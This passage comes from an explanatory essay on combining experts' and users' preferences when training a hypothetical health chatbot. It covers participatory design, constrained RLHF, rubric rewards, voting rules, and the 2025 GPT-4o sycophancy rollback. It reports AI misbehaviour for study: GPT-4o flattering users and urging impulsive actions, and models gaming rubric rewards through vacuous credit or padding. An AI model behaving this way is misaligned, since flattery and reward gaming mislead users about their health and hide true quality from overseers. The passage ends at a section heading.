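In a study with 12 experienced practitioners, people using Orbit explored designs more efficiently and were more aware of trade-offs. All 12 worked in the industry, so the study is weak evidence that patients could use such a tool. Displaying weights may also make an objective look more exact than it is. Users should see the replies each setting produces, since a weight like "reassurance: 0.4" means little by itself.

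### Consultation without power

Critics of participation argue that it often gives people a voice but no influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) analyses 80 papers that describe their approach as participatory AI and draws on interviews with 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. *Power to the People?* (2022) shows that "participation" can range from improving a system that affects a community to helping marginalised people challenge those in power. Contributing to a system doesn't necessarily give people control over it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems assembled from components contributed by different people, but the researchers ran those systems centrally and say they did not put collective governance into practice.

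*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that collecting individual preferences and adding them up is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm, and it cites Lee and colleagues' work as an example of this approach. Besides voting, the food rescue participants wrote rules and set the groups' shares. But the organisation had already decided to introduce an algorithm, the researchers selected the final factors, and a dispatcher could ignore the recommendation. Most participants wanted the dispatcher to keep that freedom, because a person might have information that the algorithm lacked.

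The safeguard is to state in advance which decisions the participants will make, which they will only advise on, and who can overrule them. Participants should be able to answer "none of these" or "don't build it". If the invented company rejects a proposal, it should publish the reason and the name of the person responsible. This also helps to keep people involved. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause participation fatigue.

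### Who is missing, and who defers

Both projects described in detail had narrow panels. All but one of the food rescue participants were white, and the people who ate the food had no vote. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them because, according to Lee and colleagues, these clients usually knew nothing about the rescue process and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Those staff know their clients well but could still misjudge them, as the dispatchers misjudged their volunteers. The 26 people in the heart transplant study came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. Another 22 started but gave up after about eight questions on average, so the final weights come only from people willing to finish.

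A team can reduce this problem by setting quotas for the people most affected, paying for their time and offering a shorter version to those who would otherwise drop out. The hypothetical company should recruit people who have delayed care because of cost or fear, as well as enthusiasts who use the chatbot daily. It should then compare the answers of people who left early with the early answers of those who stayed. If the answers differ, recruiting a larger panel in the same way won't solve the problem.

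Experts may dominate even a representative panel. Users may defer to clinicians on values as well as on medicine, or may not want to contradict them in public. In Pittsburgh, people built their models in separate sessions, which gave them some protection from this pressure. But five participants discussed the vote shares at a workshop that included the organisation's staff, and 13 of the 15 people who gave a view thought staff should have the largest share. They may well have been right, but it is hard to argue for giving people a smaller share when they are in the room.

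For this reason, the users in the invented example should record their views privately before and after meeting the clinicians. They could also meet on their own first, with a clinician joining only to answer factual questions. If the users' views move towards the clinicians' after the joint meeting but the clinicians' views never move towards the users', the facilitator should find out whether the users learned something or gave in.

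### Agreement on words

Clinicians and users can also agree on a sentence but mean different things by it, as the developers with the hashtag rule did. Lee and colleagues note that even people who fully share a principle tend to disagree about how to put it into an algorithm. In their project, every group valued short distances and wanted to help recipients in greater need, and one participant was pleased that everybody was "on the same page". But staff gave travel time and the date of the last donation far more weight than anything else, while the other groups weighted the factors more evenly. Participants also disagreed about whether to favour large or small organisations, and a written statement of shared principles would not have recorded any of these differences.

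The clinicians' check on their own rubric can also test a rule that two groups share. Suppose the hypothetical clinicians and users all accept the rule "Reassure the user when it is safe to do so." Each person reads 20 new conversations alone and marks whether the chatbot should have reassured the user. If both groups give the same majority verdict on 17, the rule settles those cases. The other three might all involve an older user with a mild symptom, whom the clinicians want to warn and the users want to reassure. If a more specific rule for older users doesn't settle those three, the developers receive the rule with the disputed cases and both groups' verdicts.

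## Building both sets of goals into the training objective

After the talks, the developers of the hypothetical chatbot have an agreed rule, a few disputed cases and separate ratings from clinicians and users. Training increases a single number, so the developers have to combine the two sets of ratings into one score for each answer. Where clinicians and users still disagree, the result depends largely on the formula the developers choose.

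In one of the disputed cases, an older woman has a mild headache, and the chatbot might give her one of three answers. The frank answer lists the serious causes and tells her to see a doctor today. The balanced answer says the cause is probably minor, then lists the symptoms that would need immediate care. The reassuring answer says the headache is from tension and suggests rest. Two reward models, one trained on clinicians' ratings and the other on users' ratings, each score all three answers from 0 to 1.

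| Answer | Clinicians' score | Users' score |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reassuring | 0.30 | 0.95 |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives the clinicians' score a weight w and the users' score the remainder:

total = w × clinicians' score + (1 - w) × users' score

With equal weights, the balanced answer scores highest at 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the frank answer and 0.625 for the reassuring one. The reassuring answer scores highest if w is below about 0.38, and the frank answer scores highest if w is above 0.6.

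These thresholds hold only while both scores keep their present scales. If the developers recorded the users' scores from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the totals with equal weights would become 0.85, 1.05 and 1.10, and the reassuring answer would win even though nobody's opinion had changed. A statement such as "clinicians have half the say" is therefore meaningful only once the team has fixed both scales.

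Reward models trained on different groups' preferences don't have matching scales. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 88 per cent of clinicians prefer one answer to another, the scores differ by about 2. If 73 per cent of users have the opposite preference, their scores differ by about 1. Weighting the two models equally would then give clinicians twice as much influence on that pair, because they agree with one another more than users do. That may be reasonable, but it would not have been a deliberate choice.

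The developers can score a large set of answers with both models and divide each model's scores by their standard deviation. This gives both sets of scores the same spread, but it also exaggerates the preferences of a group that hardly cares which answer it gets. Alternatively, each group can pick two reference answers, one barely acceptable and one excellent, and the developers can set their scores to 0 and 1. People can then look at the reference answers to see what the weight means.

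Some compromises can't get the highest combined score at any weight. If the balanced answer scored 0.60 with clinicians and 0.65 with users, at least one of the other two answers, the frank or the reassuring one, would score higher at every value of w. Yet the balanced answer would be the only one that both groups scored at 0.6 or above.

The winning answer also isn't the only one the chatbot will give. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of training with that penalty:

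new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(β × score)

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose w is 0.4, so the totals are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.69, and suppose the original model gave the three answers equally often. If β is 10, the trained chatbot gives the balanced answer 44 per cent of the time and the reassuring one 40 per cent. Even if β is 100, it still gives the reassuring answer 27 per cent of the time. If the clinicians consider that answer unacceptable, a difference of 0.01 in the total is too small to stop the chatbot from giving it.

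### A minimum expert score

The developers can instead set a floor for the clinicians' score and maximise the users' score among the answers that reach it. A floor of 0.6 rules out the reassuring answer, and users prefer the balanced answer to the frank one, so the system chooses the balanced answer. A floor of 0.8 leaves only the frank answer. No answer reaches a floor of 0.95, so the developers would need a fallback, such as passing the question to a nurse. Doubling the users' scores does not change any of these results.

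The floor needs a fixed meaning on the clinicians' scale. A reward model trained only on choices can't provide one, because its zero is arbitrary for each question. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) solved this by collecting labels as well as choices. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it was free of 14 kinds of harm. They also compared pairs of answers, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

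The helpfulness choices trained a reward model. The harmlessness choices and the safety labels trained a cost model, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. The training formula treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer with a cost of zero. In the invented case, clinicians would supply the labels and choices for the cost model, and users would supply the choices for the reward model.

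Dai and colleagues used this method to train Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. They report that human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful. The same kind of rater judged both helpfulness and harm, so the study is weaker evidence about cases where the two judgements come from groups with different expertise.

To train with a floor, developers use a Lagrangian, which adds a price for falling short:

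users' score + λ × (clinicians' score - floor)

With a floor of 0.6, the reassuring answer has the highest total when the Lagrange multiplier λ is below 0.625, the balanced answer between 0.625 and 1.5, and the frank answer above 1.5. A fixed λ ranks the answers as a weighted sum with w = λ/(1 + λ) would, so 0.625 and 1.5 correspond to the earlier weights of 0.38 and 0.6. Unlike with a weighted sum, training finds the weight after people set the floor.

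*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version of the method for models that also handle images, gives the rule for updating the multiplier:

ln λ(next) = ln λ(now) + α × λ(now) × average cost

For the chatbot, the cost of an answer is the floor minus the clinicians' score, and α is the step size. The rule changes the logarithm of λ, so λ stays positive. Suppose λ starts at 0.50, α is 1 and the chatbot always gives the answer with the highest total. It first gives the reassuring answer, whose cost is 0.3, so λ rises to 0.58 and then 0.69. The balanced answer now has the highest total. Its cost is -0.1, so λ falls to 0.65 and then 0.60, and the chatbot goes back to giving the reassuring answer.

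### Limits on the average and on each answer

The chatbot keeps giving the reassuring answer because the rule applies only to the clinicians' average score. If the chatbot gives the balanced answer three times in four and the reassuring answer once in four, the clinicians' average score is exactly 0.6. The users' average is about 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the balanced answer alone. Training therefore favours the mixture, and one woman in four gets a reply that clinicians scored at 0.3.

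Good answers to one question can offset dangerous answers to another in the same way. If clinicians give 90 routine replies 0.7 each and 10 replies to emergencies 0.1 each, the average is 0.64, so the chatbot passes.

Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a limit on every answer. They replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. They also added a margin that developers can use to tighten the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a similar reason for using an average.

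In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem safety compensation. In their example, one answer has a cost of -10 and another a cost of 5. The average is -2.5, which meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. They began one experiment with a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer, but training with a penalty on each unsafe answer reduced the number of unsafe answers.

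Their penalty counts only shortfalls. For the chatbot, the total becomes:

users' score - λ × max(0, floor - clinicians' score)

With a floor of 0.6, the frank and balanced answers keep their user scores of 0.40 and 0.70. The reassuring answer scores 0.95 - 0.3λ, which falls below the balanced answer's score once λ exceeds about 0.83. A very safe reply can't offset a dangerous one. The average shortfall can't be negative, so λ doesn't come back down when the chatbot improves.

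Peng and colleagues report that the method outperformed strong alternatives on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B and improved safety across nearly all prompts. The exceptions matter for a health service, because a penalty makes bad answers rarer but doesn't forbid them. The penalty also depends on the cost model's score for each answer. If that model wrongly marks a sound reply as dangerous, other replies can't offset the mistake, and the chatbot may become too cautious. The developers can reduce this risk by having clinicians inspect borderline replies. They could also set separate average limits for emergencies and routine questions, so that safe replies about colds can't offset dangerous replies about strokes.

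Other successors to *Safe RLHF* change different parts of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet the limit, but a guarantee about average harm would still permit the mixture of balanced and reassuring answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer. It also describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not only the average.

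### Expert rubrics, with the rest left to users

Experts can also control the reward more directly. An automatic judge scores each answer against their rubric, and training raises the model's score. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such rubrics from 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers and an earlier preference label. These labels mostly reflected the judgement of general users.

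Three physicians judged every pair again and matched the users' original labels 60 to 64 per cent of the time. They were unanimous on 55.2 per cent of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Physicians therefore disagreed with users 6 to 10 percentage points more often than with each other, which is a real but modest gap. Some of it may come from careless or unstable choices by the users.

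GPT-5.1 then drafted between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, using the answer that most of the physicians preferred. One physician suggested changes and another checked the result, and they repeated this until they agreed. The 111 physicians worked for 632 hours, at a cost of about $15,000. If those hours include the labelling, they average a little over five minutes per question for three judgements and at least two reviews, which is cheap but leaves little time to think about a difficult case.

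Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with several kinds of rubric. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, and on a separate medical test that includes questions on safety and ethics. The last row of the table is for a version trained with 16,872 extra questions and with rubrics that GPT-5.1 generated from 119 general principles. The researchers derived those principles from the physicians' rubrics.

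| Reward used in training | HealthBench overall | HealthBench Hard | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| Rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Rubrics revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 |

Training on rubrics clearly raised the scores. On the hard questions, the gain was 17.7 points with the revised rubrics and 16.0 with the unrevised drafts, which the physicians had influenced only by choosing the better answer. Lyu and colleagues say that the physicians' revisions made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety and ethics score was 3.6 points lower with the revised rubrics, a difference that could be due to chance. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites evidence of a persistent gap between rubrics from experts and rubrics from models, so the developers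 of the invented chatbot should still have clinicians check the drafts, then test whether the changes helped.

A rubric can fail as a reward even if every criterion is sensible. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which an automatic judge scores an answer highly on a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. For example, a judge might credit the chatbot with naming warning signs when it has only written "look out for any warning signs".

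Most criteria also reward extra content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2 per cent of the criteria in the researchers' own rubrics rewarded the presence of something and 8.6 per cent rewarded its absence. In HealthBench the split was 76.1 to 22.5 per cent, and the effects the researchers found with their own rubrics were weaker there. The clinicians' rubric should therefore include criteria such as "does not list causes unrelated to the symptoms", or the chatbot may learn to mention everything.

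The developers can limit the rubric to matters on which experts have authority and agree, and leave everything else to users. *RubricsTree* (2026) takes a step in this direction by training on the HealthBench criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, such as sending emergencies to hospital and avoiding unsafe advice. Users' scores can then choose between answers that do equally well on the rubric:

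reward = rubric points + 0.5 × users' score

Rubric points are whole numbers and users' scores run from 0 to 1, so user feedback can never outweigh a rubric point. Suppose the rubric for the headache has three criteria: the reply names the urgent symptoms, says when to seek care and avoids giving a diagnosis. The frank and balanced answers earn three points each and the reassuring answer earns none. The rewards are 3.2 for the frank answer, 3.35 for the balanced answer and 0.475 for the reassuring answer, so the balanced answer has the highest reward.

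If the clinicians added a criterion that every reply must recommend a visit today, the frank answer would win by 4.2 to 3.35, however much users disliked it. Each new criterion leaves users less to decide, so the clinicians should have to show that it concerns safety or accuracy rather than taste. Experts can also use the rubric to require the model to defer to users. For example, one principle in *ClinAlign* requires the model to follow a lay user's instructions about language, format and length.

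Lyu and colleagues replaced the users' choices with the physicians' rather than keeping them to settle ties, so their results support only the rubric half of this design. Their tests also relied heavily on automatic judges, which can't establish whether lay users would like the trained model's answers.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Both groups include people who answer carelessly, and a training formula can give their choices less weight. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value t for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

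P(rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-t × (r(A) - r(B))))

All raters share the scores r, but each has a separate t. If A scores 1 point more than B, a rater with t = 1 should choose A 73 per cent of the time. A rater with t = 0 should choose it half the time, so the system can learn nothing about the scores from that person's choices. A rater with t = -1 should choose A only 27 per cent of the time, so the system treats that person's choice as evidence for the other option.

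Training estimates the scores and the trust values together. All raters start with equal influence, so the larger group sets the initial direction of the scores. Raters who agree with those scores then gain trust, raters whose choices are unrelated to the scores lose it, and raters who consistently disagree get a negative trust value. Reversing the sign of every score and trust value would fit the choices equally well, so the method needs a reliable majority to find the right direction.

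In simulations with such a majority, the method found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time. It also did better than three other methods on four simulated control tasks when some raters were adversarial. Hosseini and colleagues call anyone who compares two options an "expert". In each simulation, the researchers knew the correct scores.

Clinicians and users have no such answer key for how much reassurance a reply should contain. Suppose 90 users and 10 clinicians compare frank and reassuring answers to many questions, and the users usually choose the reassuring answer while the clinicians usually choose the frank one. The method would give the clinicians negative trust values because they consistently disagree with the majority, just as it would for a group of saboteurs. Each time a clinician chose an answer with a warning, training would raise the score of the answer without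 it. With 90 clinicians and 10 users, the users' choices would count in reverse instead.

A trust value near zero is ambiguous too. If answer length is unrelated to the shared scores, the method will treat someone who always chooses the shorter answer as if they chose at random.

The developers can avoid the worst of these errors by estimating trust separately within each group and not allowing negative values. They can also compare each user's trust value with that user's repeated ratings. A user who gives the same answers a week later but has a low trust value probably disagrees with the majority and isn't careless. Hosseini and colleagues mention an earlier method, Crowd-PrefRL, that can identify minority viewpoints, though in its tests every user had to judge every pair.

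Trust can also vary by subject, giving clinicians more weight on medical facts and users more weight on goals. Hosseini and colleagues cite research on expertise that depends on the situation, but the cited researchers specified who was expert in what and left estimating expertise from feedback as a separate problem.

Active teacher selection uses raters' reliability to decide whom to ask. The system sends each question to the available rater whose answer it estimates would be most useful. According to Hosseini and colleagues, early work assumed that the system already knew how reliable each rater was, and later work let the system infer it. The hypothetical developers could use this method to reserve clinicians' time for questions about warning signs. But if the system underestimates how reliable a group of users is and stops asking them, it will stop collecting the answers that could correct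 its estimate. The team can prevent this by sending some questions to randomly chosen raters.

### Hidden groups and voting rules

Recording who is a clinician doesn't identify every group that matters. Some users may want reassurance and others full detail, and a single reward model for all of them will merge the two preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that such a model in effect ranks answers by their Borda count.

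Suppose 40 clinicians and 60 users rank the three headache answers. The clinicians rank them frank, balanced, reassuring, and the users rank them in reverse. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the frank answer gets 80 points, the balanced answer 100 and the reassuring answer 120. The reassuring answer wins, although a weighted sum that gave clinicians the same 40 per cent weight would choose the balanced one. The rankings don't record that clinicians consider the reassuring answer far worse than the other two.

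Halpern and colleagues explain in their review that Borda tends to favour broadly accepted answers over those with intense but narrow support. In the invented food donation example, the middle option won. But when two groups rank the answers in exactly opposite orders, the larger group gets its first choice.

Adding similar answers can also change the result. Suppose the developers add a slightly clumsier copy of the balanced answer, and everyone ranks it just below the original. With four answers, a first place earns three points. The original balanced answer now gets 200 points, the reassuring answer 180, the frank answer 120 and the copy 100. The balanced answer wins only because the developers included a near-duplicate. This could easily happen by accident, because language models often produce many versions of the same reply. The review describes a correction that gives less weight to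 answers that are similar to others, but the developers have to decide how similar answers must be for it to apply.

A reward model can rank two answers incorrectly even when everyone agrees which is better. It scores all answers with the same parameters, so fitting the common comparisons well may force a mistake on a rare one. The review presents a proof that this can reverse a unanimous preference in simple reward models, and cites an extension to more complex ones. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. The developers can check for them by listing the pairs on which all clinicians and users agreed and counting how many the reward model gets wrong.

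Better data can recover some of the hidden information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of types. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Another approach is an explicit vote. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) learns a small set of shared reward functions and represents each person by the weight they give each one. A jury of these personal models ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, because near-duplicates don't change its result. In the invented case, instant-runoff voting would choose the reassuring answer with or without the copy, since 60 of the 100 voters put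 that answer first.

A jury lets the developers see who is on it, how each model voted and what would happen under another rule. In Freedman's demonstration, both the jury's membership and the voting rule could substantially affect the outcome. The demonstration used simulated people with the values of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so it doesn't test how well the models represent real voters. The company would still have to decide how many seats clinicians get, and could use the shares participants had already agreed on.

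Halpern and colleagues also discuss methods that choose a lottery over answers when majority preferences form a cycle. This may be fair to the voters, but two patients with the same symptoms could get different advice by chance. In a health service, developers should use such a lottery only among answers that clinicians accept.

### Estimating each group's score separately

Developers sometimes ask a language model to judge how well an answer serves all parties. The judge must estimate how satisfied each party would be and decide how much each party counts. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one judge does both. They created 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and wrote 55 versions of each, changing the presentation but not the facts.

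Changing how a plan was presented changed its score, though it should not have. For the better plans for eight people, changing the presentation caused 2.6 times as much variance in scores as scoring the same text repeatedly. In one case, discussing the travellers in a different order raised a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

Zheng and colleagues attribute part of this instability to changes in how much weight the judge gives each person. Their method, DECOMPR, calculates the weights from the request before anyone sees a plan, then scores each traveller's satisfaction separately. A model trained with these scores achieved an average group benefit of 7.07 and a fairness score of 49.8, compared with 6.50 and 46.4 for a model trained on a single overall judgement. Training on the overall judgement lowered fairness from the original model's 48.1.

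The improvement can't all be credited to fixed weights, because DECOMPR also checked facts with software tools and judged one traveller at a time, and the training comparison did not test these changes separately. The researchers found that weight changes accounted for only 2 to 7 per cent of the variance in scores. Changing the weights typically moved a score by 2.6 per cent of a standard deviation with two travellers, compared with 14 per cent with eight. A system that serves only clinicians and users would therefore gain little stability from fixing the weights.

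Developers still have a good reason to fix the weights, because otherwise nobody can say what they were. The developers should have separate models estimate the clinicians' and users' scores, and should write down the rule for combining them before seeing which answers it favours. They shouldn't copy DECOMPR's weights without discussion, however, because DECOMPR gives more weight to travellers whose needs are hardest to satisfy, which is a judgement about fairness that the participants might not share.

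### Personal answers above a common floor

A chatbot doesn't have to give the same answer to users who want different things. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on combined preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60 per cent of people prefer direct replies and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, the combined model will be direct with everyone. In Gârbacea's view, personalisation helps the minority without making the majority worse off.

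That is convincing for differences in taste, because a user who likes short replies loses nothing if someone else gets long ones. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) studied 40 students who asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated ordinary replies 3.71 out of 5 and replies adapted to their level of knowledge 4.36.

*ExPerT* can also infer a person's knowledge from their question and typing rhythm, with an average error of about 0.4 on a five-level scale. But the replies in the satisfaction test used students' self-reported levels, so the higher ratings don't depend on the inference. The ratings also measure satisfaction, not understanding. The invented chatbot could use a similar method to explain a warning in simpler or more technical words, as long as every version contained the warning.

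A personalised chatbot still needs expert limits, because a personal reward model learns what someone prefers but not whether the preference rests on a mistake. The user in the headache example scores the reassuring answer at 0.95, so a fully personalised chatbot would give it to her. If she would change her mind after learning that a headache can be dangerous at her age, personalisation has only fitted the chatbot to a preference she holds because she lacks that information.

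Each user also provides too little data on the cases that matter most. Freedman cites research that needed only ten comparisons to estimate one person's weights. Ten choices about colds and rashes may show how long a user likes her replies to be, but they are little help in predicting how she would want to be told that she might be having a stroke. A user's preferences also can't stand in for those of other people affected by the advice, such as the care-home residents in the earlier example.

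Gârbacea accepts that personalisation brings risks such as manipulation, and proposes "bounded personalization", which adapts to individuals while keeping safety constraints that apply to everyone. In the invented case, the company could apply the clinicians' floor of 0.6 to all users, which would rule out the reassuring answer, and then use each user's own scores to choose among the remaining answers. The first user would get the balanced answer, while another user who scores the frank answer at 0.8 and the balanced one at 0.6 would get the frank answer.

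### Matching the rule to the cause

Most systems will need several of these rules. Developers can choose a rule for each kind of dispute based on the causes they found in the disputed pairs.

| Cause of the gap | Rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty question or unstable answers | No change to the objective: repair the question and collect new ratings | Training on noise as if it were a preference |
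| Careless individuals | Reliability weights, estimated within each group | A consistent minority loses its influence |
| Users lack a fact that experts know | Share the fact and ask again; use an expert rubric for what users can't check | Criteria that regulate taste |
| Experts lack a fact that users know | Revise the rubric or the floor before training | Experts enforce advice that users can't follow |
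| Serious harm, or harm to other people | A floor for every answer | An inaccurate cost model makes the system too cautious |
| Different views of a risk that falls only on the user | An agreed weight, or the user's own choice, above the floor | A change of scale alters the weight |
| Different tastes in tone, length or detail | Personal settings above the floor | A setting removes a necessary warning |
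| Hidden groups that must share one answer | Separate reward models and a published voting rule | Near-duplicate answers change the winner |

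## Checking the trained system with both groups and deciding on release

The chatbot is trained to raise the combined score from the reward models, so a high score is weak evidence that it serves clinicians or users well. Both groups need to test the finished system, and someone has to decide what to do if it satisfies only one of them. OpenAI faced a similar decision in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and later said it had made the wrong decision.

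### The GPT-4o update

The fullest description is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). For each update, its developers test many small training changes separately and then combine them. Training includes reinforcement learning with weighted rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

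Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on prepared questions (offline evaluations), and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It also ran a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. These testers were experienced model designers, not experts in a field such as medicine. No pre-launch test tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

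OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI states these events as fact, but it called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made some cases worse, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was less cautious and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports a version trained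 without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence that rewarding user approval can lower other scores, because Meta varied the weight on that reward.

According to OpenAI, its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The company had just started rewarding the model for thumbs ratings, so the new version was likely to do well on that measure whether or not it served users better. An A/B test of the invented chatbot would have the same weakness.

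The testers' unease turned out to be justified, but one case doesn't show that unease reliably predicts problems. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble. A team that records every warning and its outcome can learn how far to trust such warnings.

### What developers changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

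OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the developers scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In preliminary measurements of real use, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scorer it used in training also produced these results. If it did, the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever that scorer detects.

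OpenAI still used feedback from users to train the router, which chooses the model that answers each question. The training signals included users' preferences, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

The company also brought in more domain experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that responses missing the desired standard fell by 65 to 80 per cent. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, described a newer benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped shape. It covers everyday conversations about stress and relationships as well as crises. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and faced at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from it. Outside researchers had also found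 improvements in later models, which is stronger evidence than the company's own measurements.

Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies over long conversations. On mental health, 98.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies complied with policy, compared with 82.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 99.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On self-harm, the figures were 97.7, 86.8 and 85.6 per cent. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these aren't rates for ordinary use, but they show that a new version can perform worse than an earlier one. The card has no separate section on sycophancy, though it includes tests for emotional reliance, a related problem.

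There is less detail about other developers. A personal research log, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), gives a second-hand account of Anthropic's own measurements, in which its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1.

### Separate tests for clinicians and users

The invented company should test the system separately with each group, using questions and raters that played no part in training. Where possible, it should also use a new measure. For example, if thumbs ratings went into the reward, the users' test could use ratings given a week later. Some of the clinicians who score the replies should be people who didn't write the rubric.

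Past conversations are a good source of realistic questions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent conversations and having the new model write another. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company used this method to predict how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur, then compared the predictions with real use. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. Some errors were far larger, and the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user changes after months of reassurance.

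Emergencies again need a separate test set. Even if the chatbot handles all 60 emergencies in a small set correctly, its true failure rate could be about 5 per cent.

The clinicians' test also has to include cases in which agreeing with the user is right, because otherwise a chatbot could pass a sycophancy test by contradicting everyone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a test that labels each user's claim for validity, stakes and openness so that the scorer can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting.

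The user's tone also matters. *SyPS* (2026) warns that tests with a single neutral prompt may underestimate the risk, because real users express confidence, distress or a wish for validation. For example, one invented user might report a three-day headache, and another might report the same symptoms but add that she is sure it's stress and wants to hear that she is fine. The system should tell both users which symptoms need urgent care.

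No single sycophancy test covers everything. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three published tests, which check whether a model abandons a factual answer under pressure, sides with the user's stated beliefs, or protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas. The first and third matter most for health advice. Models' responses to indirect signs of danger also need testing. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a suicide benchmark from the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases.

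Answer length can distort the clinicians' results. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. But GPT-5.1's answers were much longer, which gave them more chances to earn points. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. The invented company should report the average answer length for both versions and decide before the test whether to adjust the scores for it.

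### A release test with a rule fixed in advance

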